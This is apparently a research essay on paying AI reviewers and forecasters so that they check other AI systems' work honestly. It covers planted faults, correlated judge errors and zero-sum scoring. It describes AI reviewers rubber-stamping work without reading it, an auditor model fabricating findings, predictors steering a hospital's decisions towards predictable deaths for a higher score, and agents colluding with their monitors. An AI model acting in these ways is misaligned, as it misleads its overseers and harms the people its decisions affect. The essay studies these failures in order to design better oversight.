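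Their rule is applied before any tool runs, so it can't use what a search finds. *CaRT* (2025) trains agents to decide at each step whether to continue, using the success rate they would have had by stopping there. A developer of forecasters could do something similar by asking for a probability after every search and scoring each one. Over many questions, the agent could learn how much another search usually improves its score. It might then keep searching on a question priced at 50% and stop early on one priced at 99%, where even the full answer is worth only 99 cents.

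## Applying the rules to AI systems that check other AI systems

An AI reviewer reads another system's work, such as a block of code or a research summary, and reports how likely it is to be faulty. The buyer can treat the report as a forecast of a more expensive verdict, such as a careful expert's judgment of the same item. Most items are sound, so the easy consensus is "nothing wrong here", and a reviewer can copy it without reading anything.

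AI judges too often accept incorrect work. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, had a panel of AI judges check solutions step by step. Excluding one model's solutions, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. It is unclear from this result whether the judges did too little work or did it badly, but in either case a buyer would be paying for checks that missed most of the errors.

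### The reward for finding a rare fault

Suppose 2% of items are faulty, and a full review costs $0.50 and always matches the expert's verdict. Under the ceiling on capped rules, the review can raise the reviewer's expected pay by at most 2% of the top payment, so the top payment must be at least $25 an item to cover the review. A V-shaped rule with this cap pays $25 for a verdict of "faulty" and $0.51 for "sound", in each case only if the expert agrees. A reviewer who reads the item earns $1 on average, and one who always says "sound" earns $0.50. If the expert verifies only one item in ten, the top payment must be at least $250.

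The problem gets worse as the system under review improves. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the top payment would have to be $500 even if the expert verified everything. Challengers on the blockchain system TrueBit have the same problem when every solver is honest, and blockchain researchers call it the Verifier's Dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou prove in *It Takes Two* (2024) that no payment rule can keep both sides honest all the time if reviewers only pass or fail the work, sound work always passes and checking takes effort. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows that for any fixed reward, skipping the check becomes the best strategy when the fault rate is low enough.

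Imperfect reviewers need larger rewards. If a reviewer catches 90% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound items, the gain from reviewing shrinks to 80% (90% minus 10%) of what it would be for a perfect reviewer, so the required reward rises from $25 to $31.25. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor for training. When a checker's verdicts serve as another model's reward, the training signal is multiplied by the share of good answers the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts, so a checker that approves everything provides no signal.

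### Planting known faults

The buyer can raise the fault rate by planting faults. If 20 of 1,000 real items are faulty, adding 225 items with known faults raises the rate from 2% to 20%. The table again assumes a reviewer who is always right.

| How the buyer sets up the review | Top payment needed |
|---|---|
| No planted faults, expert checks every item | $25 |
| No planted faults, expert checks one item in ten | $250 |
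| Planted faults, expert checks every real item | $2.50 |
| Planted faults, expert checks one real item in ten | $6.25 |
| The same, plus 129 items already known to be sound | about $3 |

In the fourth row, the buyer knows the truth about all the planted faults but about only 98 of the sound items. A reviewer that always said "faulty" would seldom lose a payment, so the payment for correctly saying "sound" has to be larger. Adding items that an expert has already cleared fixes the shortage of known sound items.

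Planting faults lowers the largest payment but not the average bill. In every row, the reviewer earns an average of about $1 an item, and the buyer also pays for reviews of the added items. The buyer saves more by having the expert check fewer items. If each check costs $20, checking 100 items instead of 1,000 saves $18,000.

All of this fails if the reviewer can tell planted faults from real ones. Only 2% of the items it recognises as real are faulty, so it has no more reason to read them than it would without the planted faults. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises this objection to planting mistakes on blockchains, where the planted mistakes might come from only a few known participants.

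Convincing errors take work to produce. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers, ten in each. Models found the first batch so easily that the test was useless, and making the errors harder to find required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

Planted faults alone also don't measure false alarms. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model with too many documents to audit for planted absurdities invented some of its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI overseers more detailed records of the steps another model claimed to have taken. The overseers still caught nearly every error, but some rejected sound work more often. A buyer who pays only for faults found would encourage both kinds of false alarm, whereas under the V-shaped rule a reviewer that raises a false alarm gives up its payment for "sound".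 *EngTrace* has a good test for this, which shows a judge the same step with and without a planted defect and counts a catch only if the judge flags the defective version and not the other.

The buyer must also adjust the reviewer's probabilities. If a reviewer learns that 20% of items are faulty, but the rate among real items is about 2%, then evidence that leads the reviewer to give a 50% chance of a fault implies a chance of about 7.5% for a real item. This conversion assumes that the planted faults resemble the real ones.

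*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes how TrueBit plants errors without harming the customer. The solver first commits to both a right and a wrong answer, and a random draw decides which one it posts. If it posts the wrong one, a checker who objects wins a jackpot, and the solver reveals the right answer. About one task in a thousand contains a planted error, so a check that costs 50 cents needs a jackpot of at least $500.

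### Several reviewers on one item

A second reviewer who sees a first verdict of "sound" has an even stronger consensus to copy. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of faults, raise false alarms on 10% of sound items and make their mistakes independently. After a first verdict of "sound", the chance of a fault falls from 2% to about 0.23%, and the top payment needed for a second review rises from $31.25 to about $276. If the buyer hides the first verdict, $31.25 is still enough.

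An item that the first reviewer has flagged, however, has about a 16% chance of being faulty, so a second review needs a top payment of only about $4. A sensible arrangement would be to send the second reviewer all the flagged items and a random sample of the others, without saying which were flagged.

TrueBit hides challenges from other checkers until the deadline. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing TrueBit's planted errors with a proof that each participant ran the computation itself. Each proof includes the participant's own secret, so participants can't share one result. This method suits a program that anyone can repeat exactly, but not a judgment about whether an argument is convincing.

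Paying only the reviewer who finds a fault first starts the same kind of race as paying only for the first report in a market. Each of the two reviewers in the example finds 90% of the faults, but if they are equally fast, each is first on only 49.5%, so the prize must nearly double. Splitting the prize equally among everyone who reports the fault by a deadline avoids the race.

Under an equal split, an operator who shares a prize with one rival could report from two accounts and collect two-thirds instead of half. TrueBit's jackpot pays two finders half each and three finders a quarter each, and each further finder halves the share again. A second account therefore gains the operator nothing, and a third loses it money.

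### Reviewers that miss the same faults

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. The size of the problem depends on how much the reviewers' misses overlap. In a batch of 1,000 items with 20 faults, a reviewer that misses 10% of faults leaves two. A second reviewer with the same miss rate, whose misses were independent of the first's, would find 1.8 of them on average. If it cost $500 to review the batch, that would be about $280 per additional fault. If the misses had a correlation of 0.56, the second reviewer would find only about 0.8 faults, at about $630 each, and an exact copy of the first reviewer would find none.

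The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By Kish's formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

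Hossain and colleagues found more independence when they mixed strong and weak models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller open-weight models raised that to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models above, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate. Adding a second version of one model, trained from a different random seed, contributed only 0.11 of an independent judge.

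Unanimous agreement can be misleading too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better. The study counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree on these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

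A buyer should therefore pay a second reviewer for the faults it catches that the first one missed. Before hiring it, the buyer can estimate the number of such faults cheaply by using planted ones. Paying the two reviewers for agreeing, as in peer comparison, would reward them for the mistakes they share.

### When the forecast changes the verdict

If the buyer discards an item without checking it, no one learns whether the advice was right, as with a cancelled project. The buyer should therefore randomly select which items the expert checks, regardless of the reviewer's verdict, and not show the expert that verdict.

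People tend to defer to an answer they have already seen. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check answers from an early version of GPT-4. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. After researching a question online, they became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. In another experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but didn't improve their accuracy overall.

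An expert who defers to the reviewer's forecast gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an expert would find an item faulty with probability 70%, but moves a quarter of the way towards the reviewer's forecast. Under the Brier payment, the reviewer's most profitable forecast is 80%, which raises the chance of a "faulty" verdict to 72.5%. Chan proves in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that every strictly proper rule has this problem when forecasts pull outcomes towards them, unless the true probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. If extreme forecasts instead make the outcome less predictable, forecasters tend to understate their confidence.

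Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and penalizing it for misreporting. An audit is more likely to detect misreporting the further the forecast is from the honest one. The forecaster has no reason to influence the outcome, because its pay doesn't depend on the outcome. But the auditor has to work out what the honest forecast would have been, and Chan doesn't know how to impose the penalty on an algorithm. For a reviewer, hiding the forecast from the expert is simpler.

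### When the forecast determines the action

A buyer that needs a forecast to make a decision can't ignore it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any number above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% death rate, and any other number leads to no extra care and a 90% death rate. A predictor that maximises its score will report exactly 70%, so the patient won't get the extra care.

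The hospital could request a forecast for each of the two decisions and score only the one for the decision it takes. The forecaster would still have an incentive to mislead, as the $100 Brier payment shows.

| Forecast chance of death | Hospital's decision | Actual chance of death | Predictor's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% without care, 20% with care | Treats | 20% | $84 |
| 90% without care, 95% with care | Doesn't treat | 90% | $91 |

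The predictor earns $7 more by steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome, which is that most of these patients die.

Hudson's joint scoring rules pay each of two or more predictors its own score minus the average score of the others. If two predictors both gave the misleading forecasts in the second row, each would expect zero. If one switched to an honest forecast of 20% for treatment, the hospital would treat the patient, because it acts on the most hopeful forecast it receives. The honest predictor would then expect to win $56.25 from the other. A predictor who exaggerated the benefits of a bad option would lose money in the same way. Steering the decision towards a predictable outcome earns nothing, because it raises everyone's score equally.

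Hudson proves that the decision-maker then chooses the best action in every equilibrium, and that only this kind of zero-sum scoring provides the necessary incentive. In a toy environment, training models on the zero-sum score prevented them from manipulating decisions, and could stop models that had already learned to do so.

The main theorem assumes that every predictor already knows the true probabilities. If instead one predictor had researched only the treatment, it would expect to outscore its rival on that option, so it would have a reason to steer the hospital towards treating. The payments add up to zero, so the buyer also has to pay a fee to cover the cost of research. For a given decision, subtracting a rival's score doesn't change what a predictor gains from work, and neither does subtracting the consensus's score. Two copies of one model that made the same mistakes would always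 tie.

The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) research agenda, in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, still lists as an open question what to reward when reporting a probability changes that probability.

### Paying for arguments that change someone's mind

Some items have no outcome and no expert verdict, only arguments that a person has to weigh. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two models for such cases. The market maker predicts what the person will believe at the end, and the trader earns a reward for an argument that moves this prediction as far as possible. They take turns until the prediction stops moving, and the developer then keeps only the market maker.

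Suppose the market maker predicts that the person will be 90% sure a program is sound. If the trader points out an untested case and the prediction drops to 40%, the trader earns a large reward. As in a market scoring rule, repeating old information earns nothing. A misleading argument shouldn't earn much either, because a good market maker will anticipate the rebuttal.

Both models must be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its score on the current turn. Otherwise, the trader could raise its total score by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger expects this to be easier to check than debate's requirement that a model optimize only for the current debate. Even if everything works, the market maker predicts what the person would believe after hearing the arguments, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may be more convincing than true ones.

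Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the idea by prompting existing models, with the same model in both roles. They compared its final answers with its first ones on five sets of factual and ethical questions. Average gains for the Qwen models were between 6 and 10 percentage points, while averages for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. Some of the improvement may come from giving a model several more chances to think. The researchers didn't test what happens when the trader argues in bad faith. They also didn't train the models on the proposed rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about the incentives.

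### Markets for information about information

A reviewer could also sell its findings, but a buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, gets around this by having an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) that the agent can still overpay for a misleading fact. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the chance to 40%, but a second lowers it to 20%. With a logarithmic payment of $100 a unit, an agent who sees only the first fact would value it at about $31. The two facts together are worth about $4, so the seller has a reason to withhold the second.

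Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the agent buy more information from the market about an offer before deciding on it. The agent can then do the same for any new offers, down to a fixed depth. It keeps everything it buys, because a fact bought to judge an offer may also matter for the original decision. For instance, someone choosing dinner might learn that a raw legume is toxic and, while checking that claim, find out that boiling removes the toxin. The researchers prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer can't expect to do better with any other protocol that bases each decision only on purchased information and the offers already open to inspection.

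This protocol is for information that sellers already have. The paper proposes a separate "marginal value mechanism" for information that is costly to generate, including the output of AI models in training. Copies of a model contribute one after another, and the buyer records what it would do after each contribution. At the end, the buyer uses everything it has learned to work out how much each contribution improved the decision, and pays that amount minus the cost of generating the contribution.

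For example, suppose releasing a sound program is worth $10 and blocking it is worth nothing. One reviewer reports a fault, so the buyer decides to block the program. A second reviewer spends 50 cents to show that the report was wrong. The first reviewer's contribution is worth −$10 in hindsight, and the second earns $9.50. A reviewer who expects someone to refute a false alarm therefore does better by saying nothing.

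The paper gives a counterexample to its own mechanism. Suppose a true claim would improve the decision by one unit, a misleading objection costs little to make, and answering the objection costs 100 units. Nobody will pay to defend the claim, so nobody will make it. The paper expresses the hope that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but doesn't prove it. Many real software faults are probably easy to demonstrate once found, but a claim that a long argument is sound may cost much more to defend.

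### Whether models respond to payments

If a model keeps doing what training reinforced regardless of the operator's contract, it might also never try to influence a decision, even when doing so would raise its score.

Hudson describes four ways a model could still come to pursue its score. It might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Developers or markets might select the models that score best, even if no one trained them to influence outcomes. A model trained only on past events might keep its habits in a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Finally, developers might build powerful models by some method other than the usual one of gradually adjusting parameters. Selection seems the most relevant here, because buyers will tend to keep the reviewers that earn the most under their rules.

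UK AISI asks which equilibrium concepts describe AI systems that can make credible commitments to one another, and how limits on the systems' reasoning change the predictions. Its open questions also include what "independence" between models must mean for schemes that rely on it, and how to prevent AI agents and the systems that monitor them from colluding. It also asks how a model would behave if it knew its answers could lead developers to retrain it.

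Little experience exists to settle these questions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. A buyer could still run a small test by training copies of one reviewer under two payment rules and giving both the same hidden mix of faulty and sound items. If the reviewer trained under the rule with the larger theoretical gain from work doesn't catch more faults at the same false-alarm rate, the buyer has no reason to pay for that rule.
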